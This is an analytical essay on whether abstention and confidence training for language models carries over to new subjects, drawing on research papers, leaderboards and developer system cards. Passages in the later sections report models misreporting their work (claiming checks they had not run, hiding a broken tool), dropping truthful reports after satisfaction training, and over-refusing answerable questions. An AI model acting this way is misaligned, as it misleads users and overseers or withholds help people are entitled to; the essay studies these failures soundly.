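A large gain on the training subject doesn't show that a model will improve on other subjects. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics to say "I don't know" when they were likely to fail. On AIME, their most cautious setting had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for a right-or-wrong reward, and its share of correct answers was only 3.1 percentage points lower. But a model could achieve this by learning which kinds of mathematics problem it tends to get wrong, which would not help it judge whether it remembers someone's birthday.

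### Four things that may carry over

Each of these can carry over to a new subject without the others:

- knowledge, measured by accuracy when the model has to answer every question
- the habit of abstaining, measured by how often it says "I don't know"
- the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC
- the confidence levels themselves, measured by expected calibration error (ECE)

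Suppose a developer trains a model on history and tests it on 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions. In both subjects, the model states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 30% for the other half. The last column shows its score at an error penalty of 3 if software withholds answers with stated confidence below 75%.

| Subject | Right at 90% | Right at 30% | ECE | AUROC | Score |
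|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 0 | 0.81 | 30 |
| Chemistry | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −50 |

Most of the ranking has carried over to chemistry, but the confidence levels have not. The developer can correct the levels by checking a sample of chemistry answers and finding that those given with 90% confidence are right about 50% of the time. This correction would not help if the ranking had failed, because the confident answers would be wrong as often as the others.

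### A test protocol

A test that changes everything at once can't show why a gain disappeared. It is better to hold out one factor at a time.

| Factor held out | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | History | Chemistry, in the same format |
| Question format | Open questions | Multiple choice, or no instruction to say "I don't know" |
| Difficulty | Problems the starting model solves 40–80% of the time | Problems it solves less than 20% of the time |
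| Answerability | Questions with a missing detail | Questions with a false premise, or about recent events |
| Language | English | Translations of English test questions |

The comparison then has four steps:

1. Give the starting model and the trained model the same questions, including a control set in which nothing has changed.
2. After each abstention, require a best guess, to measure knowledge separately.
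3. Withhold the starting model's least confident answers until it abstains as often as the trained model.
4. Compare the right and wrong answers that remain.

Step 3 matters because almost any increase in abstention can look like progress. Suppose the starting model answers 90 of 100 chemistry questions and gets 40 right, while the trained model answers 60 and gets 36 right. Accuracy on answered questions has risen from 44% to 60%. But if the starting model also gets 36 right among its 60 most confident answers, training has only raised the confidence threshold for answering. A second comparison, with a model trained for the same amount under a right-or-wrong reward, separates the effect of the new reward from that of extra training.

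Answerability needs particular care because questions can be unanswerable for several reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues found that more accurate models abstained better on mathematics problems with missing information, but worse on questions about events after their pretraining data ended.

Graders also have to recognise false denials. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concerned features that the game's wiki documented only after the researchers' cut-off date. Asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore provide 0 points. That is a confident falsehood, though a lenient grader might count it as an abstention. Counting such denials as abstentions changed some of the paper's findings.

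Their results also show how much abstention depends on retrieval. One round of retrieval increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Letting the model request up to two more rounds reduced correct abstention in 30 of the 40, with little change in accuracy. The test protocol should therefore use the same retrieval system as the finished product.

### Stated confidence on unseen datasets

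RLCR, which rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence, has some of the most detailed out-of-domain results. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or mathematics. They tested the HotpotQA model on six unseen datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics, and the mathematics model on five. They also trained two versions of a separate classifier to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct. The table shows the version with the lower calibration error on unseen datasets.

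| Training data | Method | ECE, similar → unseen | AUROC, similar → unseen | Brier score, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.66 → 0.58 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong reward | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.28 |
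| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.28 |

On the unseen datasets, RLCR did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on every measure in the table, and at least as well as the classifier. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made the model's calibration on these datasets worse than it was before training, when its ECE was 0.40 on the first group and 0.45 on the second.

But a model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 50% confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.23 on the first group of datasets and 0.20 on the second, and a Brier score of 0.25 on both. The version trained on HotpotQA did slightly better than this baseline, and the one trained on mathematics did slightly worse. The fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that confidence levels carry over. AUROC gives better evidence about ranking, and it hardly fell for the version trained on HotpotQA.

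The results for individual datasets show how confidence levels changed for the models trained on HotpotQA with the second version of the classifier, which was trained on the Brier score.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, right-or-wrong reward | ECE, classifier | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
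| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

If RLCR was overconfident at every level on SimpleQA and underconfident at every level on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model would then have adjusted its confidence to the new subjects, but by far too little, because its accuracy on the two differed by 79 percentage points.

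The two cases in which another method beat RLCR are less impressive than they look. The model with the right-or-wrong reward was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it is nearly always close to 100% confident and happened to get 91% right. The classifier had an ECE of only 0.06 on SimpleQA, where almost every answer was wrong. But on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, its ECE was 0.63, which implies an average confidence of about 17% if it was underconfident throughout.

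RLCR also led to lower calibration error (ECE) on the unseen datasets than ordinary reinforcement learning did in two other models trained on HotpotQA. ECE was 0.20 versus 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.17 versus 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

A version of RLCR that began with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics got only 43.8% of the unseen questions right, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The drop was mostly due to formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. The model often found the right answer while reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line instruction to the prompt not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

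### From mathematics to obscure facts

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to state its confidence on mathematics problems, then tested it on SimpleQA. The table compares the trained model with the original model, the critic from their other method, and three much larger models.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
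| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic value | 3.1% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The paper's abstract describes the small model's calibration error as on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but this is true only of Gemini. The abstract on the ICLR conference page leaves out this comparison and claims only that the reduction in hallucination carries over to factual questions.

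Low accuracy can make a low calibration error easier to reach. A model that gets 5.8% of its answers right can achieve an error of 0.058 by always stating 0% confidence. Gemini, which gets 54.5% right, would have an error of 0.545 if it did the same. To get close to zero with constant confidence, it would have to state about 55%, which requires a good estimate of its own accuracy on this kind of question.

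If the small model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 52%, although 94% of its answers were wrong. With a threshold of 50%, it would choose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions. That is much better than the original model's 14%, but worse than the 94% it would get by always abstaining.

The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is stronger evidence of transfer because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right. The score of 0.70 is still well below the 0.90 the model reached on BeyondAIME's mathematics problems. The gain is measured against the original model, not one trained on the same mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward, so part of it may come from extra training in reasoning.

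The critic's results show that better ranking does not guarantee accurate confidence levels. On SimpleQA, it ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did, but its calibration error was 0.67, up from 0.06 on BeyondAIME.

### Abstention on unfamiliar tests

RLEC trains one model to follow a confidence target in the prompt. He et al. trained it on mathematics and HotpotQA, so four of their eight benchmarks resemble the training data and four do not. The table shows scores averaged over the targets. A model that refuses every question scores 0, and one that answers every question correctly scores 0.55. All three models started from Qwen3-4B-Base.

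| Benchmark | Resembles training data? | Right-or-wrong reward | RLEC | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Yes | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| MATH-500 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | −0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MMLU-Pro | No | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPQA | No | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| AA-Omniscience | No | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| SimpleQA Verified | No | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

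RLEC's average gain over the right-or-wrong reward was 0.08 on both groups of benchmarks. The equal gains may overstate how well the training transferred, because answering less often could raise scores more on the unfamiliar benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, RLEC's score improved although its accuracy when answering hardly changed, so it must have abstained more. The tendency to abstain carried over to obscure facts, but there is little sign that the model could tell which ones it knew.

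The comparison between RLEC and RLCR changed with model size. On the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR scored higher than RLEC on all four unfamiliar benchmarks. On the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC scored higher than RLCR on the two tests of factual recall, and RLCR scored the same as the right-or-wrong reward on SimpleQA Verified (−0.31). A method may therefore not transfer equally well in another model.

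Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on CRAG. The method gives errors a negative reward and abstentions a neutral one. They compared it with the version of R-Tuning that replaces unknown answers with "I don't know". The table shows the shares of correct and wrong answers for Llama-3.1-8B without documents. All four datasets contain factual questions, but only the one in the first row closely resembles the training data.

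| Test | Before: correct / wrong | TruthRL: correct / wrong | R-Tuning: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training source) | 40% / 45% | 39% / 16% | 26% / 40% |
| Natural Questions | 44% / 49% | 44% / 31% | 26% / 43% |
| HotpotQA | 34% / 54% | 33% / 19% | 23% / 27% |
| MuSiQue | 11% / 65% | 8% / 16% | 5% / 25% |

On Natural Questions, TruthRL removed 18 percentage points of errors and almost no correct answers. Random abstention would have removed about as many of each, so some ability to pick out likely errors carried over. R-Tuning removed far more correct answers than errors on Natural Questions, as it did on CRAG itself.

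The difference was greater on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The untrained model got 83% right and 16% wrong. TruthRL got 85% right, got 13% wrong and abstained on only 3%, so training on CRAG's unanswered questions had not made it refuse mathematics problems. R-Tuning abstained on 91% and got 2% right.

Much of that damage probably came from the short answers in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 16%, while fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning kept it at 80%. A model that has learned to answer immediately may no longer be able to solve such problems, so some of R-Tuning's refusals may have been justified. Either way, users lost answers the original model could have given.

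The gain can also disappear within one dataset when the form of the question changes. Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, for example by asking which of two things is larger. On these, R-Tuning's error rate was 44%, higher than the untrained model's 40%, while TruthRL's was 17%.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt or spread too far

A model may learn to abstain only when the prompt includes an instruction to do so. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before each conversation. This is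 easy to do, but a test that includes the instruction can greatly overstate how well a model abstains without it.

A prompt can also cause the opposite failure, in which the model refuses questions it could answer. Thakur and colleagues found that another benchmark's instruction to answer only from the supplied documents made models decline many of the answerable Minecraft questions.

Training models to abstain has produced mixed results. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning had the best refusal results of the models compared on SelfAware, a test that includes unanswerable questions. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that models trained to abstain through instruction tuning struggle to do so in other domains.

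The table brings together the main out-of-domain results.

| Method and training data | Tested on | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, HotpotQA | Six unseen datasets | AUROC: 0.68, compared with 0.50 for a right-or-wrong reward | ECE was little better than from always stating 50% |
| RLCR, mathematics | Five unseen datasets | AUROC: 0.60, compared with 0.52 | ECE was worse than from always stating 50% |
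| Stated confidence (Wu), mathematics | SimpleQA | AUROC: 0.56 → 0.70 | Accuracy stayed near 6%, with average confidence around 50% |
| RLEC, mathematics and HotpotQA | Four unfamiliar benchmarks | Higher scores on all four | Scores stayed below zero on three |
| TruthRL, CRAG | Three other factual datasets | 18 to 49 points fewer errors | Slightly fewer correct answers on two |
| TruthRL, CRAG | GSM8K | Errors: 16% → 13% | Abstention stayed rare |
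| R-Tuning, CRAG | GSM8K | Errors: 16% → 6% | Correct answers: 83% → 2% |
| Refusal training, half of prompts with an instruction | Prompts without the instruction | Nothing | No correct refusals |

All of these tests are in English, so they leave transfer between languages open.

### Do different tasks share an internal signal of truth?

If a model had one internal signal that marked its answers as true or false on all subjects, training on a single subject could teach it to report that signal on all of them. If the signals differ between tasks, training would have to cover more tasks.

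Damani and colleagues cite *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024), which found that models' activations contain information about errors that their answers don't reveal. The study also found that error detectors trained on one dataset often failed on others, which suggests that the activations carry several error signals rather than a universal one.

In the RLCR experiments, a simple probe trained on the final-layer activations of the ordinary mathematics model transferred poorly to other domains. Its AUROC was 0.65 on mathematics, 0.53 on average on the unseen datasets and 0.44 on SimpleQA, which is worse than chance. A shared signal could still exist, because the probe may have learned features specific to mathematics or missed information that a larger network would find.

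After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's AUROC stayed near 0.68 on unseen datasets, which is evidence that the model learned something not specific to HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model reasons about its uncertainty, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve, and it uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge the answer. They tested only the first directly. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, ECE on the unseen datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, so the analysis explains only part of the gain.

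They also tried training only the analysis and confidence, starting from a model already trained for accuracy. The resulting model's AUROC on the unseen datasets was 0.57. The gap between the two methods could mean that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other, but it could also be because the methods started from different models.

### After further training

A gain that carries over to new subjects can still disappear when the developer trains the model again. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that a model became much less honest on FalseQA's misleading questions after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. The researchers could still detect the limits of the model's knowledge in its activations, and a few steps of training on examples of honest refusal restored the lost behavior. They conclude that the model still knew its limits but fine-tuning had damaged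 its ability to express them.

The activations are better evidence for that conclusion than the quick recovery is. A model could also refuse more of the misleading questions because it refuses more questions of every kind.

Preference training can weaken the same link between what a model has reason to believe and what it claims. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the association between the information given to a model and its explicit claims, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It fell from 0.58 to 0.27 after training for immediate user satisfaction. The model's beliefs, as estimated with multiple-choice questions, changed much less, so the drop came mostly from the model no longer reporting the truth rather than from confusion about it.

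These findings suggest a way to diagnose why a model abstains less after an update. The developer can train a probe on the new model's activations and test whether the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones in the affected subject. If the probe does, a short round of abstention training may be enough. Otherwise, the developer may need new labels for what the model knows, and should also check whether the probe works outside the subject it was trained on.

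## What released models show

Most of the experiments described so far changed one part of training and compared the results. A released model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once, such as its size, training data and access to search. Its scores can therefore show that it states falsehoods more or less often than its predecessor, but rarely why.

### Scores in autumn 2026

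Artificial Analysis asks every developer's models the same AA-Omniscience questions, without search. On November 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis named the three leading models on each measure in version 1.1. Two of the measures are enough to work out the rest. With S for the net score (correct answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) and h for the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly),

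accuracy (%) = (S + 100h)/(1 + h)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was (54 + 11)/1.11, or about 59%. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 41% of questions, or about 5% of the total.

Where a model's score on one measure is missing, the rankings still limit what it could be. For example, the third-highest accuracy on the list was 66%, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its "max" setting can't have scored higher than 66%. Settings such as "high" and "max" control how much a model reasons before it answers.

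| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | At most 66% | At most 18% | At least 16% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | At most 49% | 2–4% | About half or more | At most 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high), September | At most 65% | At most 21% | At least 14% | 44 |

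The last row comes from the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintained in September, before the questions changed, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but gave neither a correct nor a wrong answer to about half or more of the questions. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%.

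The Claude scores also include a "default fallback", which suggests that a second model handled some of the requests. If so, the scores measure a combination of models rather than the effect of training a single model.

The best scores have risen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13. It was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September, before the questions changed.

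Developers' relative positions have also changed. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and OpenAI's and xAI's positions mainly to accuracy. Fable 5.1 now has the highest accuracy, and its hallucination rate works out to about 69%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Developers publish their own results in system cards, which are reports on a model's safety and behavior. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the hallucination test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measures how often Astra makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI says Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, especially at low reasoning settings.

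This test uses realistic questions, but it may favor newer models. If GPT-5.6 Sol made some of the flagged errors, the questions were chosen partly because it failed them. The test also misses errors that users didn't notice. Neither of its two measures covers abstentions or correct claims, so a model could improve its scores by saying less. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use.

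Two other tests in the card concern false statements about the model's own work. In one, the task would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as Astra. In the other, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about coding tasks, such as reporting checks it hadn't run, four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such claims and ran both tests without the standard instructions used in its products.

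OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* gives its factual error rate on deliberately difficult prompts as 7.7% at low reasoning effort, compared with 11.4% for GPT-6 Sol. According to DonanımHaber's *OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol modelini tanıttı*, a Turkish report, OpenAI says the new model's error rate stays within 1.9 percentage points of Astra's across reasoning settings.

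Anthropic's cards include tests that count abstentions. One is 100Q-Hard, its own set of difficult factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% right without search or other tools and was unsure about 12.9%. That leaves 27.0% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

Other Anthropic tests measure different faults, and the press has mixed them up. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8% on two tests of "input hallucinations", where higher is better. The article describes Anthropic's results as similar to OpenAI's error rates of 5.8% to 10.9%. Anthropic's scores imply failure rates of about 10% and 8% on those tests, while OpenAI's figures are shares of responses containing incorrect information, so comparing them doesn't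 show which company's models make fewer factual errors. Opus 4.7 also failed to challenge a false premise in 22.8% of cases, which OpenAI's figures don't measure separately.

### o3 and o4-mini against o1

OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI doesn't define the denominator of its hallucination rate, but the SimpleQA figures make sense as shares of all questions. If that is right, the models abstained on the questions counted as neither correct nor hallucinated.

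| Model | PersonQA: correct / wrong / abstained | SimpleQA: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% / 16% / 37% | 47% / 44% / 9% |
| o3 | 59% / 33% / 8% | 49% / 51% / 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% / 48% / 16% | 20% / 79% / 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 attempted a share of the questions 29 percentage points higher than o1 did. Correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong ones by 17, so o1 is the better model if a wrong answer does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. OpenAI also reports that o3 makes more claims, both true and false. It attributes o4-mini's poor results to its smaller size, which leaves it with less knowledge of the world, but says that the difference between o1 and o3 needs more research.

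The change looks like the effect of a right-or-wrong reward, which tends to increase accuracy and discourage abstention. But OpenAI trained all three models, including o1, with large-scale reinforcement learning, so this isn't a comparison between models with and without it. The card doesn't give the reward for abstaining. Testing this explanation would require two versions of o3 trained with different rewards for "I don't know".

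OpenAI doesn't say alongside these results whether the models had search tools. They probably didn't, because models that can search get nearly all such questions right.

### GPT-5 against its predecessors

GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than its predecessor, o4-mini, mainly by abstaining. The full-sized GPT-5 differed much less from o3. GPT-5 got 49% of SimpleQA right and 44% wrong in tests by Kalai and colleagues, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong in OpenAI's card. The 7-point difference in error rates is approximate because the figures come from separate tests.

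GPT-5-mini abstained on about 75% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, compared with about 14% for GPT-5, so its abstentions aren't simply a result of knowing less. Whatever OpenAI did to make the small model more cautious either didn't apply to the large one or had much less effect on it. A claim that "GPT-5" hallucinates less could therefore be true of both models but describe very different behavior.

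OpenAI also tests its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. The table gives results for GPT-5 and two later versions, as reported in a secondary source, Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

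The size of GPT-5.2's improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Its two rates are 47% and 34% lower than GPT-5.1's, but only 27% and 21% lower than GPT-5's, because both rates rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

Browsing made a bigger difference than either update. The 5.8% for GPT-5.2 matches CCStartup's figure with browsing enabled, and the rate without browsing was 10.9%. If OpenAI had tested one model with browsing and the next without it, the comparison would have shown mostly the effect of browsing.

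### GPT-5.5's record accuracy and high hallucination rate

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed that the model, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience (57%) but also a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures are consistent with the net score of 20 that Jackson and colleagues list.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% incorrectly, or 0.65 false answers for every correct one. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* mistakenly claimed a ratio of 1.51, which is 86 divided by 57. The 86% rate applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

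The next table compares GPT-5.5 with other models on the same version of the benchmark. The shares come from published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores, and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Tested | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Late 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
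| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | April 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | April 2026 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave fewer wrong answers, only because it got more questions right. If the hallucination rate had stayed at 81%, the rise in accuracy alone would have reduced errors from 49% to 35% of all questions. A slightly greater tendency to guess raised the actual figure to 37%.

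Google's improvement, by contrast, came from abstaining much more often. Accuracy hardly changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the error rate fell by about 18 points. The two companies' progress looks similar if you compare only error rates.

GPT-5.5 is better than Opus 4.7 only if an error does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good. It is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got almost as many questions right, only if an error does less than about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

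### Why the scores don't identify a training method

Separating knowledge from abstention narrows down the possible causes of a model's score, but many remain. A model may be able to answer more questions correctly because it is larger, has better pretraining data or reasons for longer. It may abstain more because of relabelled examples in supervised fine-tuning, an error penalty in reinforcement learning, preference training or a sentence in the system prompt.

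OpenAI's disclosures don't establish which of these matters most. In the Astra card's section on data and training, OpenAI says it filters diverse datasets and uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, try different strategies and recognise mistakes, but it names no method for reducing factual errors. Elsewhere in the card, it mentions alignment improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If all three changed, a comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't isolate the contribution of any one of them.

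Artificial Analysis tests the Claude and Gemini models from the outside, so its results contain no evidence about how Anthropic and Google trained them. Training that penalises errors could explain Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate, but so could several other factors.

Outsiders can trace such changes more easily when developers release a model after each stage of training, as they did with Tülu 3. A company that doesn't want to release its intermediate models could still publish the share of questions each one answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

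Small differences between models may not come from training. After OpenAI changed some of Astra's published results, including its hallucination figure, a spokesperson told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in responses with major errors is within that range.

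### Checking a developer's claim

Before accepting that a new model makes fewer confident errors, a reader can ask:

1. What is the rate a share of? It could be all questions, all claims, all responses or only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.
2. Did correct answers or abstentions change too? A fall in errors from 40% to 20% means little if correct answers fell just as much.
3. Did both models have the same reasoning setting, prompt and access to search?
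4. Who chose the questions, and did they select ones that the older model had got wrong?
5. Is the comparison with the previous release or with the best earlier one?
6. Has an outside tester found a similar change, and has the developer revised the figure since publishing it?
7. If the developer credits a training method, did it train the same model with and without that method?
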